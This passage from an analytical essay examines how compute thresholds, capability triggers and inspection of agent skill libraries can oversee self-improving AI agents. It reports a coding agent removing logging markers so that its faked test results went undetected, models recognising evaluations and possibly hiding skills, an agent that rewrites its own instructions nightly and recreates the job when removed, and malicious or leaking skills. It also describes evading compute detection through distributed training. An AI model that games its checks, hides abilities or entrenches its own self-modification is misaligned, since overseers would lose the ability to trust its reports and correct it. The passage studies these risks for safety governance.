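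If California's count gives the same totals, most of these models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if any of its models were above the threshold, but its models below the threshold would not trigger the duties that depend on a model's own total.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic has confirmed the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. backslashN calls the figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for the strongest models having used more, and that the consequences depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov's reply is reasonable, but it also means a regulator can't set a threshold well without knowing that amount, which keeps falling.

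Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. A capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would then need only $10^{25}$ FLOP in a little over three years at the lower rate, or in about 15 months at the higher rate.

Developers can also make up for less training by using more compute at inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ if the model reasons for longer or tries many times. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but repeated attempts clearly help when a program can check the answers. A model that solves a problem on average once in 100 independent tries will very probably solve it at least once in 300. Open-ended systems gain even more from extra attempts because they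 can build on earlier successes.

Training compute hasn't always grown from one model to the next either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. The article attributes the drop to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. Epoch's researchers expected growth to resume with GPT-6. So compute still matters a great deal, but ranking models by training compute no longer reliably ranks them by capability.

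### Runs that nobody reports

A threshold also depends on developers reporting their compute totals honestly. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise training. Chips that keep a tamper-resistant count of their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

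Rahman used a simulation to test whether a well-funded developer could avoid detection by training one model across many small sites. Such training appears feasible even with ordinary internet connections, though it becomes much less efficient as the number of sites grows. Reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments, so the costs are uncertain. Rahman recommends protecting against such schemes with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and a duty to register clusters by their memory as well as speed.

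Transformer argued in 2024 that secret frontier training was vanishingly unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. That is a fair point about large training runs by established companies, but the operator of the 10,000-attempt agent has no reason to hide anything, since the run is legal and far below any threshold.

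### The case for a rough filter

Defenders of thresholds treat compute as an initial filter, not a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it is the best filter available for deciding which models deserve closer examination, and that evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what the developer has to do. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, the only downside is an unnecessary test.

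Transformer makes the same case, arguing that without a filter, every developer would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, which small companies could not afford. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, tend to correlate less well with capability, and many can be measured only after release.

Hooker, whose objections Ansari summarises, considers compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and because thresholds ignore what happens at inference. Heim and Koessler's defence can hold even if that relationship is fairly weak, as long as the filter rarely misses a dangerous model. Misses matter more than false alarms, which only lead to an unnecessary test, because a missed model is not tested at all. The example run would be a miss. The filter can still usefully select the agent's base model for testing, but that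 test happens before the agent has built any skills on top of the model.

The threshold also faces pressure to rise. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports on a draft federal bill that would treat models above $10^{25}$ FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it would eventually cover much smaller companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP, 100 times the proposed figure. Kaplan's numbers, published four days after Sacks spoke, suggest a gap of less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. Sacks may still be right that more companies will exceed $10^{25}$, but a threshold high enough to exempt them would miss more of the efficient models, and neither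 figure would cover the example run.

### Counting more of the computation

One proposed fix is to keep counting a system's compute after release, but it is difficult to decide whether to include the base model's. If an agent's total includes the $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP used to train its base model, every product built on that model starts above the EU threshold, even a recipe assistant. If only new compute counts, the example run totals $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, far below the threshold.

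A separate, lower threshold for additions would avoid this. Rahman describes a proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would ban pre-training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and fine-tuning above $10^{23}$, and monitor training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. If the agreement counted inference too, the example run would fall within the monitored range. A government can also set a lower threshold for a risky subject, as the revoked US order did for biology, but this helps less when nobody knows which subjects a run will explore.

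A threshold this low would cover a lot of ordinary activity if it included inference. Suppose 100 million people each exchange 1,000 tokens a day with a chatbot that uses the same model. The chatbot processes 100 billion tokens a day, as many as the agent does in all 10,000 attempts. The agent differs in that its later attempts build on earlier ones, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

Regulators could instead ask what the computation is for. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel of experts advised California to make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The recommendation, which is not yet law, would cover agents that improve AI systems but not an open-ended search for new chemicals.

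Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. These methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models, and a user who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Cloud companies would also have to handle huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't. For an open-ended run on a commercial service, recording how much each customer uses may be practical, but it would not reveal what the agent has learned.

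### Triggers that don't depend on a model's total

A law can attach duties to the company instead of the model. SB 53 already reserves some duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the full licensing scheme in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Duties on the company could cover every internal run, whether the skills end up in parameters or in a text file, but they would not cover a small group that spends $100,000 running an agent on someone else's model.

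OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing shared limits on pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, together with other measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers this much better than compute alone, because it reflects gains in efficiency. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives some of the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's index:

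| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake. The measure is useless for an agent whose underlying model stays frozen, because the model's pretraining loss stays the same no matter how many skills the agent adds.

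Other proposals tie duties to stages of development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally. California's panel recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing during the run matters most for an open-ended system, because an assessment at the start can't cover skills the system hasn't developed yet.

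A count of operations could determine when those tests happen. If the operator of the example run had to pause the system, save its state and retest it after every $10^{21}$ FLOP, there would be 20 reviews, one for every 500 attempts. Faster hardware would bring the reviews closer together in time but would not let the agent make more attempts between them. The rule would have to count inference, which current thresholds don't. Even 500 attempts could be enough for a dangerous skill to appear and be used before the next review.

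## Can capability tests trigger a stop in time?

Pausing a run every 500 attempts helps only if the operator then tests for the right skills and acts on the results. Several large AI companies have written themselves rules for such testing and response, known as frontier safety frameworks. The company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it and says in advance what it will do if a model has that capability. A test result that requires a developer to take a stated action is called a capability trigger.

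Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe an ideal framework as having paired thresholds. If a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards has to reach the other. If it can't, the company should pause development or deployment until it can. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. These scores reflect what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

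### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, names four dangerous capabilities: helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automating research. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any model used only internally that poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If it finds such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

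Internal models matter because they can be a company's strongest. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model.

These rules leave gaps for an open-ended run. A risk report doesn't have to cover a model that is still in training, and biological skills alone don't require it to cover an internal model. The rules also apply to models, so an agent could add 1,000 procedures to its skill library without requiring a new report, as long as the underlying model stayed the same.

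What a company does after a trigger is also less fixed than "if-then" suggests. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers this more honest than leaving in place promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

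OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May, tracks biological and chemical skills, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels for each skill. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, adds that a High rating in cybersecurity probably also calls for safeguards before large-scale internal use. But OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for the Critical level, so the rule, taken literally, means that development of a model at that level has to stop.

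The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. DeepMind promises regular tests. When a model reaches a critical level of capability, the company reviews the case for its safety before release and, for some levels of research ability, before large-scale internal use. The tests have an "alert threshold", set low enough to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next round.

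### How early the alarm has to sound

The right position for an alert threshold depends on how fast the capability grows and how long the testing takes. Suppose a capability doubles every $d$ months, the company tests every $\tau$ months and needs $a$ months to analyse the results. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger in one round. The company then learns that the model has passed the trigger only after $\tau+a$ months, and by then the capability has grown by a factor of

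$$2^{(\tau+a)/d}$$

If a capability doubles every three months, tests are run every three months and analysis takes one month, the capability can grow by a factor of $2^{4/3}$, or about 2.5, between crossing the trigger and the test result that shows it. The trigger therefore has to be below the dangerous level by at least that factor.

For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours (an invented figure), and the company sets the trigger at 40 hours. A model that scores 39 hours doesn't set it off. Three months later the model scores 78 hours and does, but by the time the analysis is finished it has reached 98. The warning comes just in time if the company can act the same day. If the response takes another two months, the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level, or 25 hours.

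The required margin grows quickly when tests are less frequent or progress is faster:

| Time between tests (plus one month of analysis) | Capability doubles every 3 months | Capability doubles every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 6 months | 5.0 | 25 |

A margin of 25 is hard to maintain because the trigger would go off while models were still far from dangerous, and a company that kept finding them harmless would be tempted to raise the threshold.

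Anthropic originally had a margin of this kind, as its first policy called for a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), a review in October 2024 found that tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that the company's methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic relied on rough predictions instead and thought this posed little risk as long as capabilities improved smoothly. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Better tests may well be worth a longer wait, but with a three-month doubling time, the change doubles the margin required.

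The jump at Claude Mythos Preview shows how a safety margin can fail even when growth isn't instantaneous. Forecasting AI Futures converted the jump in Anthropic's capability index into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 2.86 doublings in two months, from about 12 hours to 87, which is a factor of about 7. If the previous model had been just below a trigger set 2.5 times lower than the dangerous level, Mythos Preview would have reached almost three times the dangerous level. The estimate comes from an index, not from a direct test of long tasks, so the true factor could be quite different.

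### Skills that arrive in one step

A margin assumes that the capability passes through the values between the trigger and the dangerous level. Suppose instead that it is zero until time $s$ and dangerous from then on:

$$c(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<s\\ D & t\ge s\end{cases}$$

Lowering the trigger from $D/2.5$ to $D/25$, or to $D/1{,}000$, makes no difference, because the score reaches all three at the same moment. The lead time is zero at best. With tests every three months and a month of analysis, the company learns of the skill an average of two and a half months after it appears, and at most four months after.

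Growth on citrate stayed at zero in Lenski's bacteria until the ability appeared. A test that gives partial credit can sometimes show gradual progress instead of such a sudden jump, but only if someone knows which parts make up the skill.

An open-ended agent can also take many small steps between two tests, which look like one large step to the tester. At ten attempts an hour, the agent from the compute example would finish all 10,000 attempts in about six weeks, so the whole run could fall between two quarterly tests. In this case more frequent testing does help, because the skill built up gradually and the tests were just too far apart to show it.

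### What a test can miss

Tests cover only the capabilities that someone has named. Checking the results of an open-ended search for new chemicals only against known poisons, for example, will not reveal a new kind of poison. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. The companies concentrate on a few established categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and rarely describe how they would notice a new one. OpenAI keeps a second list of research categories, including autonomous replication and deliberately poor performance on tests, for which it is still developing ways to measure the danger, but people have already thought of those risks too.

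A test can also fail to bring out a skill the model has. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, for example by writing better prompts, supplying tools and allowing several tries. Anthropic acknowledged in a 2024 review that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. If better elicitation would double the measured score, the safety margin has to double too, from 2.5 to 5 in the first example.

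This problem is worse for open-ended agents, because many of them search for better tools and prompts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' self-modifying coding agent raised its success rate on a set of software problems from 20 to 50 percent without any change to the underlying model. Even an accurate test of the model with its original tools would have underestimated what it could do in later versions of the agent.

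Tests also become too easy as models improve, and a near-perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. With the hypothetical trigger at 40 hours, a model with that result could be well below the trigger or far above the dangerous level.

For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic had to replace most of its tests of research ability with a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey to be weak evidence. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 percent, so even someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have picked it. Five people first gave a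 higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had meant a different threshold or had changed their minds, although one never answered the question directly.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for months and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it arrives too late to trigger a stop before release.

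Finally, models increasingly recognise tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test might hide a skill, much as the digital organisms in Lehman and Clune's collection stopped copying themselves under test conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its argument about sabotage the possibilities that models notice tests more often than the company believes and that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

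All these problems make a reassuring test result less reliable than an alarming one. A model that breaks into a test computer can break into similar computers, but a failure may be due to a lack of skill, a poor prompt or a decision not to try.

### Certificates that expire

Even a perfect test only describes what exists when someone runs it. Sheth and colleagues make this point formally, arguing that a safety certificate issued at one time may not hold for what an open-ended system produces later. To write it in symbols, let $A_t$ be the set of artifacts that exist at time $t$, and let $r(x)$ be the harm that artifact $x$ could do. A certificate at time $t$ shows that

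$$\max_{x\in A_t} r(x)\le\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the most harm that the supervisor will accept. At a later time $T$ the set $A_T$ contains new artifacts, and the inequality implies nothing about them. A bridge inspector has a milder form of this problem, because a bridge wears out but doesn't grow new spans.

A certificate could carry an expiry date if someone could limit how fast the danger grows. Suppose each new generation can be at most 10 percent more dangerous than the last, and the worst artifact so far is at a tenth of the danger limit. Since $1.1^{24}$ is about 9.8 and $1.1^{25}$ about 10.8, the certificate is good for 24 generations, or one day if the system produces a generation an hour. But this works only if the growth limit holds, and a skill that appears in a single step would break it. Complexity budgets wouldn't guarantee the growth limit, because they don't measure danger.

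The supervisor has to test the agent together with its current skill library, and schedule the next test based on how much the agent has changed rather than when a company releases its next model.

### Biology and cybersecurity decisions in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, this led to stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, rather than a halt. These include programs that screen requests and answers, restricted access for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model.

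The safeguards need testing too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had just disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for such weapons, which it had not noticed earlier. For most of a year, then, the capability tests worked better than the safeguards they were meant to trigger.

The higher threshold covers new weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. To reach it, a model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 to match the threat more closely, and in November judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. That doubt is well founded for any threshold that depends on replacing rare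 experts, because there are few such people to compare a model with, and a model might lack one necessary skill in one version and have them all in the next.

OpenAI responded much faster to its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) calls the evidence preliminary and says that it made work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training more urgent.

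OpenAI tested before release and treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act without waiting for proof. Both practices are worth copying. By November the company had introduced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so any delay the finding caused did not last.

### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is AI progress at twice both the pace expected without much help from AI and the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without such help, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. If effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

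In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR then examined the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. After METR's separate study of the acceleration appeared in November, thezvi quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that the threshold had been crossed by then.

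The difference between a factor of 1.97 and one of 2.00 can't matter much for safety, and METR's own estimate of the speed-up, about double, was too imprecise to separate the two. With a sharp threshold, though, someone still has to decide which side the factor falls on, because duties depend on it. Under Anthropic's policy, once this threshold is crossed, an outside reviewer must examine any risk report with significant redactions.

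On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, as ETV Bharat reported. On 9 November, the safety report for Mythos 5.2 said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research.

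Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. If the threshold was crossed by 15 July, the determination came almost four months later, a delay as long as the worst one in the margin example.

On the other hand, the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Here it acted on an expected one, which is how an early trigger should work. But outsiders can't check that expectation, because the filing doesn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and the company redacted its forecasts from METR's study.

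Anthropic didn't announce a halt in the filing, and said it was still evaluating what the determination implied. Its plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The company had already done some of this work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Preparing the response before the trigger goes off shortens the reaction time, so the trigger needs a smaller margin.

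Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of its next frontier model's pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment first. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. Pausing before training has an advantage over pausing after a test, because the model that might have the dangerous skill doesn't exist yet.

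### Testing more often and looking further ahead

Defenders of capability triggers can reply that most of these delays are avoidable. Continuous testing almost eliminates the term $\tau$ in the margin. With a three-month doubling time and a month of analysis, this reduces the factor from 2.5 to about 1.3.

The analysis then becomes the main delay. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, describes three common approaches. The quickest compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, mostly with automated tests. Another checks whether the model can remove a specific obstacle, such as a beginner's lack of laboratory skills. The third simulates a large part of an attack, for instance by giving volunteers a harmless version of the task, with and without the model's help. This third approach gives the most direct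 evidence, but nobody can repeat a study with volunteers after every 500 attempts. A developer could run the quick tests all the time and, whenever a score moves unexpectedly, pause the system for a slower test so that the agent doesn't keep learning while the test runs.

Early indicators could add lead time. During training, before a model is ready for ordinary tests, a developer can measure how well it predicts scientific text. METR recommended that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research. Anthropic has begun to measure the share of its AI research that AI leads. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. This measure gives useful warning of faster research, but it helps little if people check it rarely. The share doubled about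 every five or six weeks, so readings six months apart would have shown only the beginning and end of the rise.

None of this helps with a capability that nobody has named. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune address that problem by having one model, the "scientist", invent tests for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the first. The scientist writes a new kind of task and a way to score the answers, and the subject attempts it. Tasks that are interestingly different from earlier ones go into an archive, which the scientist draws on to invent more. The method looks for capabilities using the same loop that open-ended systems use to build skills.

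Lu and colleagues tried this on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The method produced thousands of tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader areas of strength and weakness. People who checked samples of the automatic scoring mostly agreed with it. This is good evidence that a model can find skills and failures missing from a fixed list of tests. But the study was a general survey of what models can do, so it isn't evidence that a model would find a dangerous skill or failure in time.

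Whether the tests expose a particular hidden skill still depends on luck. If one invented task in 10,000 would expose it, 5,000 tasks have a 39 percent chance of including at least one such task, and reaching 95 percent takes about 30,000. The scientist may also share the subject's blind spots, especially if they are copies of the same model. And a supervisor still has to decide which of several thousand results matter, when most will be harmless but some may be stepping stones to something harmful.

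## Can inspecting an agent's skill library or archive give early warning?

Many open-ended agents leave a written record of what they have learned. A supervisor can read it without setting any task, whereas a capability test shows only how an agent performs on the tasks someone thought to set. If a dangerous skill appears in the record before the agent uses it, the supervisor has some warning.

### What an archive contains

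Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, stored each skill as a short program with a description in plain English. A program entered the library only after GPT-4 had checked that it completed its task. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a reader could see what each skill did and which others it relied on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, has an archive of whole versions of itself, arranged as a family tree. For each version, Zhang and colleagues kept the code changes, the prompts and settings behind them, and the test results. One run on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, produced 80 new versions in about two weeks, or about six a day, which is few enough for one person to read.

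The researchers wrote version 0 and gave it two tools, one to run commands on the computer and one to display files and edit them, though only by overwriting the whole file. An early descendant added a way to display a chosen range of lines. Version 24 replaced the overwriting command with one that swaps a single passage for another. The new command makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. The agent also wrote some small tests for it.

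Many later improvements built on version 24. Another version was also meant to make editing more precise, but it used separate modes for whole lines and shorter pieces of text, and blocked any edit that changed too much of the file. Zhang and colleagues found that such differences could have a large effect on performance. Later versions attempted a problem several times and had a language model choose the best attempt. The best version had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

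In *Hyperagents*, an agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces later versions. The archive therefore includes changes to how the agent improves itself, such as a lasting memory and a way to track performance. Zhang and colleagues published the logs of all the experiments.

### Abilities that leave no entry

These archives cover only what an agent has written down. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improvements that leave a model's parameters unchanged from those that training builds into them. An agent that keeps training, such as SPADE, could get better at finding flaws in software without adding a readable line to its archive. A supervisor can save the parameters after each round, but they are billions of numbers, not descriptions of skills. Chen and colleagues' SkillMaster system trains an agent to create, refine and choose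 its own skills, so even the ability to manage a library becomes part of the model.

When the model stays frozen, an entry still doesn't show everything it makes possible. Zhang and colleagues took the first and best versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine and replaced the language model inside them with a newer one:

| Share of problems solved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
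| Starting agent | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Best evolved agent | 50.0% | 59.5% |

Each agent's code was the same with both models. The newer model did no better than the old one in the starting agent but scored almost ten points higher in the evolved agent, so testing it only in the starting agent would have missed the gain. A supervisor who has reviewed a library therefore needs to review it again when the operator upgrades the model.

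### How an archive exposed a cheating agent

The clearest success for inspection came from a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model inside the agent sometimes wrote out results for software tests it had never run, especially when it had a lot of text in view. Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to fix this. To measure progress, they had the agent's code add a special marker to its log whenever it used a tool. A marker in the model's own writing meant that the model had imitated a tool's output instead of using the tool.

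One version got a perfect score after only two changes to its code. The archive showed that the second change had removed the markers, although the agent's instructions forbade changing them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check couldn't find any false reports, but the model could still make them. Another version earned a slightly lower score legitimately. One of its ancestors had improved the logging, and later ones tried ways to remove false reports from the output.

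Zhang and colleagues don't explain what first made them suspicious, but the cheat was easy to trace. It was a change to readable code, only two steps from the starting agent. The agent could edit its own log but not the archive, which separate software maintained. The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents cheated more often when it was visible.

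Reading has also uncovered honest mistakes. Ye and colleagues went through their web-browsing agents' notes by hand and found the repeated advice to use programming interfaces that the agents couldn't reach. They also found that unclear task descriptions had led to wrong notes, which then affected later tasks.

### Changes that nobody reviewed in time

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a user's email, keeps its instructions in plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent can edit these files and that the software automatically adds them to the model's prompt. An agent that changes one of the files therefore changes its own later behaviour.

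Sheth and colleagues cite a post by CrewClaw about an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to one of these files. According to the post, nobody noticed the change in the agent's behaviour for two weeks. This is a single second-hand report, so the details are uncertain. If it is accurate, the record was complete and easy to read, and comparing the file with the previous day's version would have revealed the first edit the next morning.

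Some users install this behaviour on purpose. *Self-Improving Agent v3*, a skill from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, runs a nightly job that rewrites the agent's instruction files with new lessons. At the start of every session, the agent recreates the job if someone has removed it. The registry flagged this skill as suspicious. Its scan of another skill, *Openclaw Soul*, warns that the agent may keep changing its memories and behaviour without the user reviewing every change.

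Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* (2026) reports that the registry had about 6,000 skills in February and no moderation. In less than a week, attackers published more than 230 malicious add-ons there and on the code-sharing site GitHub, and users downloaded them thousands of times. The add-ons came with detailed documentation and posed as useful programs such as trading bots, but they installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

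Sheth and colleagues attribute 512 vulnerabilities to the registry, citing this Kaspersky post. But the post says a January audit found them in OpenClaw itself and rated eight critical. The figure therefore counts vulnerabilities in the agent's software, not in the skills people shared.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, lists other audits that did examine skills. One covered about 31,000 skills and found vulnerabilities in 26.1 percent of them, though a vulnerable skill may just be badly written, not malicious. Another confirmed 157 malicious skills. The survey also lists a test set of harmful skills that work as intended, which a search for bugs alone would miss.

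Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, explains that a scanner has to look for more than dangerous commands, because a skill's ordinary-language instructions can also cause harm. These audits show that inspection can find many skills that are already dangerous. But they mostly cover skills that people uploaded, so they are weaker evidence about what an agent might invent.

### Unsafe skills that look ordinary

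Agents can also write unsafe skills themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes in an unintended and possibly harmful direction. They found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and could introduce vulnerabilities when they made and reused tools. Even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these problems.

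In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced skills from the task that produced them to the task that reused them. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to another computer, and to save this as the standard method. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs one that leaks the files.

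Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all with the same language model. In each of 25 episodes, an agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, then attempted three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over. In all 21 combinations the agent wrote unsafe skills, in 19 it retrieved one in the new session, and in 15 it then caused harm. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. The study is therefore better evidence that libraries preserve harmful skills than that agents invent them unprompted.

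A stored skill does no harm until the agent uses it again, so a reviewer who checks every entry before its first reuse can prevent harm without predicting what the agent will learn next. But the unsafe entries were hard to spot. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model rated how legitimate their unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and the average was close to 4 for most combinations.

Mao and colleagues also built an automatic reviewer, SafeEvolve. It reads each new skill together with its history and marks unsafe passages, which a second program can delete or narrow. It also keeps track of whether harm follows when the agent reuses a skill, and eventually retires skills with a bad record. They compared it with other protections on OpenClaw, using two of the skill-writing methods:

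| Protection | Unsafe share of new skills | Harm in new session | Harmless tasks completed in new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging only usefulness | 26.1% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
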